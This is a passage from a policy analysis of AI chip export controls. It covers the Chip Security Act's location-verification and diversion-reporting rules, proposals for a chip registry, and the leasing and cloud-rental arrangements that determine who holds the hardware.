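Commerce must begin an assessment of possible mechanisms on the day the law is enacted. It has 210 days to report to Congress, 270 days to propose a rule and one year to issue the final version. If the president signed the bill in late December 2026, the report would be due in July 2027, the proposed rule in September and the final rule at the end of that year.

Two phrases could weaken the rule. It must follow the recommendations in Commerce's report, so cautious recommendations would limit what it can require. It may also use only techniques that are feasible and appropriate on the date of enactment, which excludes better ones developed later.

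Two years after enactment, and once a year for three years after that, Commerce must study whether to improve the mechanisms. Each study must estimate what it would cost a smuggler to defeat them on a large scale. This estimate is useful because it can be compared with the profit on a smuggled server. Commerce may then require better mechanisms but does not have to.

### Reporting a diverted chip

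The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a July draft that shows changes to the original bill, would require a company with an export licence or other authorisation to tell BIS promptly if it obtained credible information that a chip was somewhere other than the place named in its application, that a different user had it, or that someone had tampered with it or tried to.

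This would have settled only part of the problem of the six servers. The duty would have been clear for a licensed sale, because it depended on whether the chip was at the location given in the application. But the builder that sold to Jakarta did not need a licence and had never filed an application, so it would probably still have had nothing to report.

In March 2026 the bill still made it compulsory to report credible information, according to summaries by FDD Action and the House China committee, the latter relayed in Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The June amendment provides only that the final rule "may include" a reporting requirement.

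The June wording also changes what would lead to a report. Commerce could require one whenever a mechanism fails to confirm, after a reasonable time for checks and repairs, that a chip has *not* gone to a destination of concern, even if nobody has learned that anything is wrong. If the six servers in Jakarta had been sending pings and stopped, that alone could be reportable. The newer duty is weaker in that Commerce can leave it out, but if Commerce includes it, it would cover losses that the older one would have missed.

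### How the text changed

The original text of the *Chip Security Act* (2025), from Rep. Huizenga's office, would have required chips to be "outfitted" with mechanisms that implement location verification. The Senate bill, as GovInfo published it, defined a mechanism in one sentence and did not mention audits or attestations, which the July 2025 draft added. By the end of August, another text from the House Rules Committee required only a mechanism that "permits location verification".

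| Point | 2025 bill | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| What the mechanism must establish | Where the chip is | Whether the chip has illegally gone to a destination of concern |
| Deadline for the requirement | 180 days, then one year | One year |
| Reports of diversion to BIS | Compulsory for companies with a licence or other authorisation | At Commerce's discretion |
| Later study | Included checks on workloads and ways to alter the function of illicitly acquired chips | Omits both |
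| Better mechanisms, if the study favours them | Commerce must require them | Commerce may require them |

The first change matters most to anyone who wants a chain of custody. To help find a chip stolen in Warsaw, a mechanism would have to establish where the chip is, not only that it is outside China.

The one surviving power lets Commerce keep a record of covered chips abroad, including each chip's location and current end user, and demand the information it needs from anyone involved in designing, selling, guarding or distributing them. This could be the start of a chip registry, but the amendment does not require Commerce to create one.

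### "Untested" and possibly unworkable

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026, arguing that its requirements were new, unproven and possibly unworkable. The objection had some merit at the time, because a system that works for willing customers in a trial may fail against a smuggler who controls the building and the network.

It is harder to maintain now that Nvidia requires some of its customers to use a location tool. How well such a tool resists deception remains uncertain. Nvidia did not say whether Fleet Intelligence would work against smuggling. A customer who installs the software can presumably switch it off, although the supplier would notice that the reports had stopped.

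### Security weaknesses and foreign trust

Hackers can attack a channel through which chips report to an outside server, and a flaw in it could affect every data centre that uses the chip. If the channel could also disable the hardware, an attacker who gained control of it, or a future American government in a trade dispute, could shut down a foreign bank or hospital.

The drafters reply in the amendment's rules of construction, under which nothing in the Act directs Commerce to require a kill switch, a geofence (a function that stops a chip from working outside a set area), physical changes to the hardware, or anything that would meaningfully undermine cybersecurity. FDD Action describes the equivalent clause in the March text as ensuring that the mechanisms do not affect how a chip works. The June wording is slightly weaker, because it says only that the Act does not *direct* Commerce to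 require such things and leaves the department's other export-control powers unchanged.

A mechanism that runs only in software is less intrusive than one built into the chip, but it is usually easier for someone with physical possession of the machine to tamper with.

A foreign buyer may dislike the arrangement even if it is secure. A government that buys chips for its own data centre may not want an American company to know which building they are in, and some countries restrict the data that can leave their territory. Under the amendment, Commerce must work out how the rule can apply in countries with such laws. Audits are an alternative to pings, but buyers may object just as much to a visit from an American auditor.

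Supporters also offer buyers the prospect of easier export terms. Under the amendment, Commerce must consider whether chips with security mechanisms could go to more countries on such terms. A buyer in Malaysia, where most shipments now need a licence, might well accept location pings in exchange for faster approval. But Commerce only has to make recommendations, so buyers cannot yet count on easier terms.

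### Cost

The official cost estimate looks low. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), which covers the committee's March version of the bill, estimates that BIS would need ten more employees and spend $12 million over 2026–2031. It also estimates that the bill's new mandate would cost private companies less than $214 million a year, the level at which federal law treats such costs as significant.

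But the second figure leaves out most of the costs that worry the industry. The budget office counts only what companies without a licence would spend answering Commerce's requests for information, and it expects them to have that information readily available. It does not count the cost of meeting the conditions for an export licence, including a requirement to fit a security mechanism. The estimate therefore excludes the cost of developing a ping system, running the servers or auditing hundreds of data centres.

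Nvidia has already paid for some of that work by building Fleet Intelligence. Infobae reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded in September 2026 that pings were the cheapest option. MIT Technology Review considers them the hardest to evade. If both are right, Commerce has little reason to prefer audits except where customers refuse to connect their machines.

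### Buyers who might go elsewhere

Huang has long opposed tighter controls, arguing that American companies need to compete in China. The same argument applies to tracking chips sold elsewhere, because a buyer who objects to being tracked could choose a Chinese chip with no American tracker.

Supporters reply that the alternatives to American chips are much worse. FDD Action quotes Chris McGuire, a former US official, who said the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best and expected them to be seventeen times as powerful by 2027. A buyer training a large model would give up a lot of computing power by switching to avoid a tracker. But the second figure is a forecast, and some buyers with modest needs might switch because they do not require the best chip.

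The amendment requires Commerce to assess foreign competition every year. Commerce may waive the requirements only if it finds that they place an undue burden on American competitiveness, that the mechanisms are inconsistent with national security, and that its other powers cannot deal with the foreign competition. It must then give Congress 30 days' notice, with figures.

### Is there enough smuggling to justify it?

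In early October 2026, Nvidia raised a different objection, telling MIT Technology Review that the diversion authorities and journalists had found was insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already has. FDD Action, by contrast, cites a Financial Times report that smugglers took more than $1 billion worth of controlled Nvidia chips into China in three months of 2025.

Nvidia's claim covers only the diversion that people have found. Without a way to check on chips after delivery, no one, including Nvidia, knows how much has gone undetected. If diversion is tiny, a tracking system would be the best way for Nvidia to prove it.

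### Chips that would still go missing

This kind of location check is meant to show little more than which country a chip is in. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the bill, said that exported chips "should be tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". If a thief stole a server from the cloud firm in Jakarta and sold it to another company in the city, the check would give no warning, because the server would still be in Indonesia, which is not a destination of concern. But the real owner would have lost the machine, and the supplier's records would name the wrong holder. The same would happen if the buyer were a local front for a Chinese company that used the server remotely.

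An audit could find the theft, because an inspector at the first firm would count one server too few. To find the server itself, somebody would also need to ask the second firm where it got its hardware.

Chips that never connect to an outside network are harder to track. A smuggler can run a cluster on an isolated network, and the supplier will receive no signal from it. A missing signal is suspicious, but it is also common, because owners keep spare chips in storerooms, switch off old machines and deliberately isolate sensitive ones.

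Suppose a designer has a million chips abroad and 1 per cent of them are silent for innocent reasons in a given month. If smugglers have taken another 200, the designer sees 10,200 silent chips, of which about 98 per cent have an innocent explanation. Many of the silent chips would be in the same few buildings, so there would be fewer enquiries than silent chips. Someone would still have to make those enquiries, and the ten new BIS employees would also be writing regulations and processing licences.

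Finding a diverted chip does not stop it from working. The Chip Security Act does not require a way to switch chips off, so a cluster in Shenzhen that reported its true location would keep running, though the supplier could refuse to repair it and BIS could pursue whoever sold it. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027, under which an advanced processor would need a licence to operate and would have to verify that licence before connecting. That would make a stolen chip less useful, but it would also require a kill switch, which the drafters of the Chip Security Act deliberately avoided.

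## The view that every holder should report to a chip registry

After a theft like the one in Jakarta, the supplier's records would still list the wrong holder. Supporters of a chip registry want the companies that buy and sell AI chips to keep the record correct themselves. The registry would be a database of each chip's identifier and current holder. Every holder would report each transfer, and the company in the latest entry would be responsible for the chip.

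Under US export law, responsibility already passes from one holder to the next, but outsiders cannot see who is responsible now. An investigator who finds a chip in Shenzhen has to start with the manufacturer and trace the chip forward through a series of private invoices. With a registry, the investigator could look up the chip's identifier and find the last company that reported having it.

A registry could also give sellers a reason to keep track of chips, which the knowledge standard discourages them from doing. If the law held the registered holder responsible, a seller that failed to report a sale would still be responsible for a chip it no longer had, so honest sellers would want to update the entry quickly.

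### How the proposal developed

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a directory of chip owners as part of a system for checking how companies train large AI models. Inspectors would choose chips at random from the directory, so the directory would have to include every chip. An international consortium of governments would run the directory.

Shavit's record would start before the chip is finished. A fabrication plant makes many chips on one silicon wafer and sends the wafer to other companies, which cut it up and package the pieces. If a wafer or a piece disappeared on the way, the most recent holder would be responsible. Once the finished chip reached its final owner, the directory would link the chip's identifier to that owner and would be updated whenever the owner resold or damaged the chip.

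*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes a duty on chip producers, sellers and resellers to report transfers to a ledger. Auditors would use the ledger to detect diversion and decide who was liable. The paper lists this as one option among several, and Sastry, Heim and colleagues disagreed among themselves over which were desirable.

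Two months later, Cheng's *Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy* (2024) considered how the United States might do this under its own law. According to a summary from Convergence Analysis, the research organisation that published the report, manufacturers would register their chips with BIS and companies would report transfers. Cheng did not expect the government to also require special security hardware, because it would be difficult to build and people could probably bypass it.

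Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed that the United States and its allies start with unique identifiers and a chip registry, then add a record of who was responsible for each chip and random audits of companies from fabrication plants to data centres. If a chip was diverted, the last recorded holder would be responsible, a rule Belfield credits to Cheng. Shavit had applied the same rule to unfinished chips.

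Several plans for international agreements on AI in 2025 included chip registries. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. Each member country would locate its larger groups of AI chips, submit a register of them within 120 days and update it at least every 90 days. In *Part III* of a series on building verification hardware into AI chips, Aarne and Petrie (2025) proposed an international registry that would also cover fabrication plants, data centres and AI chips without that hardware. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) included a global registry among the tools that governments could use to halt the largest training runs.

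### From manufacture to destruction

Each of these proposals describes part of the process. A registry that combined them could follow a chip like this:

1. The manufacturer gives the chip a permanent identifier and enters it in the registry.
2. The designer sells the chip and reports the first owner, which accepts the entry.
3. An owner that wants to sell the chip files a notice with its identifier, the buyer's name and the date.
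4. The buyer checks the identifier on delivery and confirms receipt. Until then, the registry lists the transfer as pending.
5. If the chip breaks, the holder changes its status and names the repairer. If the manufacturer replaces it, the new chip gets its own entry and the old one stays on the list.
6. An approved recycler destroys the chip, and its certificate closes the entry.

Chips already have serial numbers, but a smuggler could alter a label or copy one chip's number onto another. Shavit's system depends on an unchangeable identifier burned into the chip. Sastry and colleagues mention a physically unclonable function, which uses tiny differences between chips as a fingerprint. They call this a preliminary idea, and regard it as an open question how to add an identifier cheaply without harming the chip.

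A manufacturer might also make chips without registering them. Sastry and colleagues call these "ghost chips" and think they are unlikely, because advanced fabrication plants are hard to build. According to Shavit, fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make suitable chips in 2023. Inspectors could watch the production lines, or compare a plant's purchases of materials with its declared output.

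The buyer's confirmation is the least developed part of the published designs. Scher and colleagues come closest to describing one. Under their proposed treaty, a country would give at least 14 days' notice before anyone moved AI chips, and the coalition's technical body would have to approve the move. For an international transfer, the sending and receiving countries would both coordinate with that body on the route, custody and receipt, and inspectors could observe.

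They would also count a broken or surplus chip as a working one until the technical body had certified its destruction, and nobody could resell its parts without permission. Otherwise a holder could take a working chip off the register by calling it scrap. Shavit would let the consortium investigate an owner that reported many chips lost or destroyed.

### An example with 1,000 chips

Suppose a designer registers 1,000 chips to a cloud firm in Warsaw. The firm sells 600 of them to a company in Prague, and both sides report the sale. The Prague company then reports selling 200 of its chips to a reseller in Vienna, but the reseller files no report.

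| Holder | Chips held, going by senders' reports | Chips held, going by receivers' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Warsaw cloud firm | 400 | 400 |
| Prague company | 400 | 600 |
| Vienna reseller | 200 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Both columns add up to 1,000, so an official who checked only the total would find nothing wrong. Comparing the two sets of reports shows which 200 chips are in doubt, when the problem began and which two companies to call.

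The mismatch could have several causes. The reseller may have the chips and have forgotten to file the form, or it may be hiding them. A thief may have taken them from the lorry. The Prague company may have sold them to somebody else and named the reseller to clear its own entry. To find out, the official would need the carrier's delivery record and probably a count of the chips at both addresses.

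Two-sided reporting catches a mistake or a lie by one party, but if both parties agree to lie, the registry would show no mismatch. If the Warsaw firm sold 50 of its 400 chips for cash and neither side reported the sale, both columns would still show 400. If one smuggler owned the companies in Prague and Vienna, they could file matching reports while the 200 chips went to Shenzhen.

### Making the latest holder responsible

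Either company could abuse a rule that relied on its report alone. If the seller's report were enough to transfer responsibility, the Prague company could make the Vienna reseller answer for 200 chips it had never received. If only the buyer's confirmation counted, the reseller could take the chips, refuse to confirm and leave the Prague company responsible. A workable rule would probably keep the seller responsible until the buyer confirmed receipt or an independent carrier proved delivery. Sellers would then have good reason to make confirmation a condition of the sale.

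Belfield argues that making the latest holder responsible would give every company in the chain a strong incentive to detect and discourage diversion. Depending on how lawmakers wrote it, the rule could be much stricter than the knowledge standard. The Prague company would have to explain where its chips had gone, and BIS would not have to prove that the company knew about a diversion.

That seems fair for a careless company but harsh for one that has been robbed. A victim that faced a fine for admitting a theft might not report it. Lawmakers could excuse holders that report thefts promptly, but a dishonest holder could then sell its chips and report them stolen. Investigating large losses, as Shavit suggests, would be a reasonable compromise, though small losses would not be investigated.

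The rule also works only if the latest holder has something to lose. If the last entry names a shell company with no assets, the investigator can identify the responsible party but collect nothing from it. The registry could refuse to list a company until someone had checked who owned it. Or the law could make the previous seller pay if its buyer disappeared, but sellers would then avoid small and unfamiliar buyers, which is the main problem the knowledge standard avoids.

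When a server is leased, it is unclear who counts as the "holder". Shavit's directory lists the owner, which would be the finance company. The register in Scher and colleagues' treaty includes the location, so it would list the colocation provider's building. A registry could record the owner, the site and the operator separately, but it would need an update whenever one of them changed.

A chip registry could not sensibly record everyone who uses a chip, because a cloud firm's customers may change from hour to hour. If a Chinese company rented a server remotely, every entry in the registry could be correct without the company being listed.

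### Who runs the registry and which chips count

| Proposal | Who runs it | Which chips count | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | An international consortium of governments | Specialised data-centre chips, perhaps excluding the few that individuals buy | Inspectors who check AI training |
| Sastry and colleagues | Left open | Cutting-edge AI chips, perhaps only above a certain quantity | Auditors; other access left open |
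| Cheng | BIS | High-end AI chips | The US government |
| Belfield | The United States and its allies | State-of-the-art data-centre chips | Participating governments and auditors |
| Scher and colleagues | A technical body under a council of the United States and China | Groups of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents | The technical body and member countries' inspectors |

A registry under BIS would be the quickest to set up. Convergence Analysis thought the president could create one by executive order, and that only two or three American companies would need to register at first. But only Congress could give it more money, and BIS was already badly underfunded.

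The figure of two or three companies is out of date. It was based on Nvidia and AMD having more than 95 per cent of the market in 2024, when most other designers rented out their chips instead of selling them. Broadcom now ships Google's TPUs in large numbers, so a registry that covered only Nvidia and AMD would leave out a great deal of computing power.

Belfield's minimum version would collect reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, so it would cover the chips that the big cloud companies design for themselves. These six companies could easily handle the paperwork, but the record of a chip would end when one of them sold it to anyone outside the group. The small resellers that make chips hard to track would not have to report until the registry expanded.

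Scher and colleagues set their threshold by the size of a group of chips, not by company. The group has to exceed 16 H100-equivalents, so three servers with eight H100s each in the same building would count, but two would not. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would have to register anything.

The threshold makes sense for a treaty on large training runs but is less suited to finding stolen chips. A thief who took one eight-chip server would have about $250,000 of hardware at those prices and still be well under the limit. A smuggler could also split 1,000 H100s into 63 lots, each small enough to stay off the register. The draft treaty forbids this, but inspectors would have to find all 63 locations to enforce the ban. Scher and colleagues considered registering every chip and every sale but decided against it, partly because they expected few loose chips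 to remain once countries had listed the larger groups.

### Sales between two foreign companies

Deals that involve no American company are the hardest for a national registry to cover. According to Convergence Analysis, the United States had precedents in 2024 for making American organisations report transfers of military goods, but none for making two foreign companies report a sale between them. BIS could require such reports under its foreign direct product rule, but only if the rule were drastically expanded, and could threaten to cut off American supplies to companies that refused. Convergence Analysis predicts that allies worried about American surveillance would object strongly.

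BIS has since moved some way in this direction with its November 2026 rule, which requires a licence for many sales between local companies in five countries. If BIS added serial numbers to the monthly reports under that rule and asked recipients to confirm delivery, it would have the beginnings of a registry for part of the trade. But if a sale between two companies in Warsaw needed no licence, BIS would still have no record of it.

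Belfield proposes that allied governments run the registry together. The main suppliers of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment are concentrated in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so a small group of governments could start it. Other countries might join to keep their access to new chips, since a stockpile of old ones soon becomes outdated. But a government could join to get chips and then do little to check its own companies' reports.

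An allied registry would also leave out chips that China designs and makes itself, such as Huawei's, and Chinese companies would have no reason to report American chips they had smuggled in. A treaty that included China could cover both kinds of chips, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty does not exist.

### Counting the chips already sold

By 2023, companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, and Shavit warned that governments might be unable to locate many of them. To include those chips, a registry would need a census in which every holder declared its chips by a fixed date.

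The United States once had a partial version of this reporting requirement. Sastry and colleagues describe an executive order of October 2023, since revoked, that required companies to tell the government about large computing clusters, including their location and total computing power. Companies did not have to list the chips in each cluster.

Scher and colleagues would compare holders' declarations with several years of sales records from manufacturers and distributors. If the records listed 50,000 chips delivered to a country and its companies declared 46,000, officials would know that 4,000 were unaccounted for. Some might be in China, and others in a storeroom, in a recycler's yard or with a lawful buyer abroad.

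Governments could also reward owners who come forward, either by buying their chips or by offering cheap electricity to those who move them to a monitored site. Scher and colleagues suggest buying broken chips too, at a lower price, so that nobody repairs them and uses them in secret.

A chip census would work best for the largest sites. By one estimate, intelligence services could probably find data centres with about 10,000 H100-equivalents. It is unclear whether they could find sites with 1,000, and finding groups of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. A government could start with the largest sites and work down, but this would give the owners of small hidden sites more time to move their chips.

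The simpler choice is to register only new chips and wait for the old ones to make up a smaller share of computing capacity. If the world's AI computing capacity doubled every year and no old chips retired, unregistered chips would provide half the total after one year and an eighth after three. In the meantime, a company caught with an unregistered chip could say it bought the chip before the rules began. The manufacturer's production records would disprove this for a chip made after that date, but not for an older one that somebody had smuggled.

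### Secrecy and privacy

Sastry and colleagues want policymakers to settle several questions before they build a registry, including whose privacy it would affect and how a corrupt or oppressive government might misuse it. They suggest limiting it to large operators or to certain chips. They also note that governments already track many economic transactions. American businesses, for example, have to tell the tax authority about cash payments of more than $10,000.

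Companies have more to lose than individuals. A complete registry would show how much computing power each AI developer owned and how fast it was expanding. Sastry and colleagues warn that reports on the use of computing power would attract commercial and foreign spies, and that an official who left to join a competitor could take valuable knowledge with them. Reports on who has the chips would surely carry the same risks. Thieves could also use the registry to find buildings full of expensive hardware.

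A registry can reduce these risks by collecting less data and sharing less of it. It can establish who holds a chip without recording what the chip is computing. Under Scher and colleagues' plan, international inspectors could check samples of the sales data instead of reading all of it.

Someone buying a used server needs to know only whether the seller is the registered holder. A service that answered just that question could have warned the second company in Jakarta that its server was stolen. It would help more if a sale were also legally valid only once the registry had recorded it, as with land in many countries, because an honest buyer would then have to check.

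### False entries

An official looking at the database cannot tell a false entry from a true one if the paperwork is in order. Al Ramiah and colleagues distinguish between making rules, enforcing them and verifying that people have obeyed them, and argue that enforcement without verification invites secret evasion. A registry that nobody checked against the hardware would have this weakness.

In the Malaysian case that CNAS described, the smuggler could have registered all 2,400 chips correctly. The data centre would have confirmed receipt, and the inspectors would have found every chip where the registry listed it. The entries would have become false only when the smuggler shipped the chips to China.

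A registry would still have helped. Inspectors who returned later would have had a list of serial numbers to look for, and if one of the chips had turned up in China, investigators could have traced it at once to the company that last accepted responsibility for it.

Convergence Analysis predicted that a global registry would reduce smuggling immediately. This is more convincing for an established reseller tempted by one illegal sale than for an organised smuggler who can abandon a company after each shipment.

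Belfield would add random audits, and argues that they need not cover every chip or seller. A data centre that trains the most advanced models needs many chips, so auditing a small share would probably turn up some evidence of diversion, though it would probably miss a single stolen server.

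## The view that suppliers should keep the hardware and rent it out

A registry needs a new entry every time a chip changes hands, and any of those entries may be false. Supporters of the fourth view would prefer that chips change hands less often. The chip supplier, or a cloud company that governments trust, would keep the machines and sell customers only access to them.

Suppose the Jakarta firm had rented the same 400 chips in a data center that an American cloud company runs in Singapore, instead of buying its 50 servers. A dishonest manager at the firm would have no servers to sell. If the cloud company learned something alarming about the firm, it could close the account the same day, whereas a builder that had already sold the servers could only refuse the next order.

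Heim and Egan (2023) made this argument to BIS in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*. Infrastructure as a service is the rental of raw computing capacity over the internet. They wrote that an exporter of physical chips controls only the first sale and cannot take the chips back. A cloud company can recheck a customer's identity at any time, see how much capacity the customer uses, and reduce or cut off that capacity. Tools such as Fleet Intelligence can now report where a sold chip is, which weakens the contrast a little, but they do not let the supplier stop the chip from being used.

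Heim and Egan proposed identity checks on the largest cloud users and a ban on serving Entity List companies at that scale. They opposed a ban on all Chinese customers, arguing that it would push Chinese developers to build their own capacity or rent from less regulated countries, and that the United States would lose its power to cut them off later.

The withdrawn AI Diffusion Rule came close to making this view policy. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025), the rule would have let a country such as Switzerland or Saudi Arabia import up to 790 million TPP of advanced chips, or about 50,000 H100s, between 2025 and 2027. But a country could have exceeded this cap by working with American cloud companies that the US government had vetted, so in effect it could have had more chips if a trusted company held them.

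### Three arrangements

"Renting" can mean several things, and they differ a great deal in who ends up holding the chips. Contracts vary, but the usual terms under US law and commercial practice are roughly these:

| | Lease | Lease-back or secured loan | Cloud rental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | Finance company (the lessor) | Finance company after a lease-back; the borrower under a loan | Cloud company or its financier |
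| Possession | Customer or its colocation provider | The same company as before the deal | Cloud company or its colocation provider |
| Control | Customer | The same company as before the deal | Cloud company and customer |
| Inventory | Customer, against a list in the contract | Customer or borrower, which reports to the financier | Cloud company, for its own purposes |
| Inspection | Lessor, after giving notice | Financier, after giving notice | Customer normally has no right to see the machines |
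| Passing it on | Sublease needs the lessor's consent | Renting out capacity is usually allowed; selling the machines needs consent | Contract may ban resale of access |
| Default | Lessor can demand the machines back | Financier can take the machines and sell or re-lease them | Cloud company cuts off access |
| Customer's bankruptcy | Lessor must wait for the court | Financier must wait for the court | Machines stay with the cloud company |
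| End of the term | Customer returns the machines, renews or buys them | Customer returns or buys the machines; a borrower that has repaid owns them outright | Access ends and the machines stay where they are |

Only cloud rental keeps the customer from physically holding the chips. The other two arrangements add a finance company with a legal interest in machines that someone else holds.

### When the customer holds leased machines

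In an ordinary lease, a finance company buys the servers, and the customer installs them in its own building and pays rent. The contract usually lists the machines by serial number and names the site where the customer must keep them. This improves on a sale because a second company has a list of the machines that should be there and the right to go and count them.

But the lessor does not physically control the machines. If the Jakarta firm leased its servers from a supplier and secretly sold six of them, the supplier would still own them. To get them back, it would have to find them and then sue in whichever country they had reached.

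A lessor may not need to find a missing server to protect its income, because leases usually let the customer settle a loss with money. If a server is stolen or destroyed, the customer must tell the lessor and pay an agreed sum, and the lease of that server ends. Many leases also contain a "hell or high water" clause, which obliges the customer to keep paying whatever happens to the equipment. A smuggler who could sell a leased server in China for more than the agreed sum could report it stolen, pay the lessor in full and keep the difference.

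If the customer stops paying, US law generally allows the lessor to collect the machines without a court order as long as it does not breach the peace. But a data centre will not let outsiders remove servers, so the lessor needs either the operator's cooperation or a court order. If the customer files for bankruptcy in the United States, an automatic stay prevents the lessor from taking the machines while the customer decides whether to keep the lease. The machines may then spend months with a failing company that is laying off the people who maintained them.

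The end of the lease is another weak point. A customer that buys the servers can resell them like any other owner, and the lessor stops keeping records on them. If the customer returns them, the lessor has to find a new user for them, which means another handover.

### xAI's leases from Valor

One of the largest documented leases involves xAI, the AI developer that SpaceX acquired in February 2026. In SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator before its stock-market listing, the company disclosed that an xAI subsidiary leases computing and related equipment from the investment firm Valor Equity Partners and its affiliates. The subsidiary will pay the following amounts over the life of three leases:

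$6,986 million + $6,633 million + $6,587 million = $20,206 million

By the end of April 2026, SpaceX's subsidiaries had paid about $2.8 billion of this. SpaceX or one of its subsidiaries guarantees the payments and the lessees' other obligations. Valor's founder and chief executive, Antonio Gracias, sits on SpaceX's board.

As lessor, Valor would normally hold title to the equipment while the xAI subsidiary uses it. SpaceX states that it installs all of its own processor capacity, whether owned or leased, so a financier need never handle the machines. The guarantee may well cover a duty to return the equipment, but it also means that Valor can claim its money from SpaceX if servers go missing.

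Other companies then rent computing power from SpaceX. Anthropic, another AI developer, is paying SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for access through May 2029, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing*. SpaceWar, a military space news site, reports that either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice. If Anthropic uses any of Valor's equipment, Valor owns that equipment, SpaceX runs it and Anthropic decides what it computes.

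These are American companies with a great deal to lose, and nobody has suggested that any of the equipment is missing. The case shows that a lessor bargains mainly for rent, here $20 billion.

A lessor cares about getting the machines back if they will still be valuable. The price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. An eight-chip server rented out all year would earn about $165,000 at the later price, up from $119,000 at the earlier one. A lessor that expected such prices to last would have a good reason to count its servers, but it would have much less reason if a new generation of chips made the H100 nearly worthless.

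The lessor gains nothing in either case by finding out who uses the server, because a restricted company that pays on time is a good customer, at least until BIS notices the lease.

### Lease-backs and loans secured on chips

A cloud company that already owns its servers can raise money by selling them to a finance company and leasing them back. The finance company takes title, but the servers stay where they are and the cloud company keeps using them. A registry of owners would need a new entry for every chip in the building, while a registry of sites would need no new entries.

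The accounts may not show who legally owns the equipment. A commenter in *SpaceX S-1*, an online discussion of the filing, quoted SpaceX as recording obligations for some AI infrastructure as "failed sale-leaseback transactions" and put them at $9 billion. The quotation does not name the buyer, so it is unclear whether these are the Valor leases. In accounting, a sale-leaseback is "failed" when the seller keeps so much control of the equipment that accountants treat the buyer's money as a loan and leave the equipment on the seller's balance sheet. The contract may still have passed legal title to the buyer, so an investigator who relied on the balance sheet could name the wrong owner.

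With an ordinary loan, the borrower keeps title to the chips and gives the lender a claim on them as security. In the United States, the lender usually files a public notice of its claim, which warns other lenders and buyers. These notices are a poor basis for a chip registry because they can describe the security in very general terms, such as "all equipment", and need not include serial numbers or locations.

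The loan contract usually imposes further duties on the borrower, who may have to send regular reports on the equipment, keep it insured, get consent before selling it and admit the lender's inspectors. A lender that has advanced most of the price of 10,000 chips has good reason to use these rights, especially if the borrower has few other assets. The lender's interest in the chips and the borrower's reports both end when the loan is repaid.

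If the borrower defaults, the lender can normally take the chips and sell them. The lender may then put thousands of chips on the market at once, and it will want its money quickly and may know little about export controls. If the chips are in Malaysia, selling them to another local company may require a licence from BIS, so the collateral could be worth less than the lender expected.

Lenders could do more to police the use of chips if their contracts gave them a reason. Katten advises them to investigate export-control risks before lending and to add related promises and default triggers to their contracts. If renting to a restricted company without a licence put the borrower in default, the lender could demand immediate repayment. Many operators would fear that more than a fine. But the lender would still have to find out about the rental, and it might prefer to renegotiate with a borrower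 that was paying on time.

### When the customer never touches the machine

Supporters of this view usually have cloud rental in mind, which is already normal for the most advanced AI work. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* reports that cloud partners own virtually all the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use. Since two of the leading AI developers can manage without owning their chips, it is hard to argue that serious customers need to own theirs.

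A cloud customer has no chips to return when the contract ends or to sell if it goes bankrupt. If the customer files for bankruptcy, a court may prevent the cloud company from cancelling the contract for that reason alone, but the machines stay in the cloud company's building. The cloud company's own bankruptcy would be worse, because its creditors might sell the chips.

The cloud company can also keep records that no chipmaker could. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose four roles for companies that provide computing power: securing their customers' AI systems against theft, recording how much computing power each customer uses, verifying certain facts about customers and their work, and in some cases enforcing the rules by limiting access. Governments already give similar duties to airlines, which keep passenger records, check identities and refuse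 to board some people, and to banks, which must look for laundered money.

Cloud companies already have much of the information. They charge by the chip-hour, so their bills show which customer rented which type of chip and for how long. Heim and Egan explain that customers usually don't share an AI chip, which makes the records easier to interpret. Heim and colleagues think providers could probably also tell whether a customer was training a large model or running a finished one. Without seeing the customer's code and data, providers could not check what data the customer trained on or whether it had carried out a particular safety test.

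But bills only show how much customers used the chips, so some chips could go missing without changing the bills. Suppose a cloud company has 1,000 chips and rents out 90 per cent of their time. In a 30-day month, it bills for 648,000 chip-hours out of 720,000 available. If a technician steals five chips, the remaining 995 can still supply 716,400 chip-hours, so the company can serve every customer and send the same bills. It would discover the theft only by noticing that five chips had stopped responding or by counting the hardware.

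Cloud rental therefore reduces the number of companies that have to keep an inventory, without removing the need for one. That still helps a lot, because inspecting 20 large operators is much easier than inspecting 2,000 customers, and the operators expect to stay in business. But the arrangement depends on choosing them well, because the company holding the chips may itself be the smuggler, as in the Malaysian case.

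If only a few trusted companies held advanced chips, they would also have a great deal of power over everyone else. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that their proposals could affect competition and make it harder for American providers to sell to foreign governments. A foreign ministry that objected to an American company knowing where its chips were would presumably object even more if that company could switch off its computing.

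### Who is behind the account

When chips are rented out, the concern is who is using them rather than where they are. The Financial Times reported in 2023 that iFlytek, a Chinese voice-recognition company on a US blacklist since 2019, had been renting access to Nvidia's A100 chips (relayed in Slashdot's *Chinese AI Groups Use Cloud Services To Evade US Chip Export Controls*).

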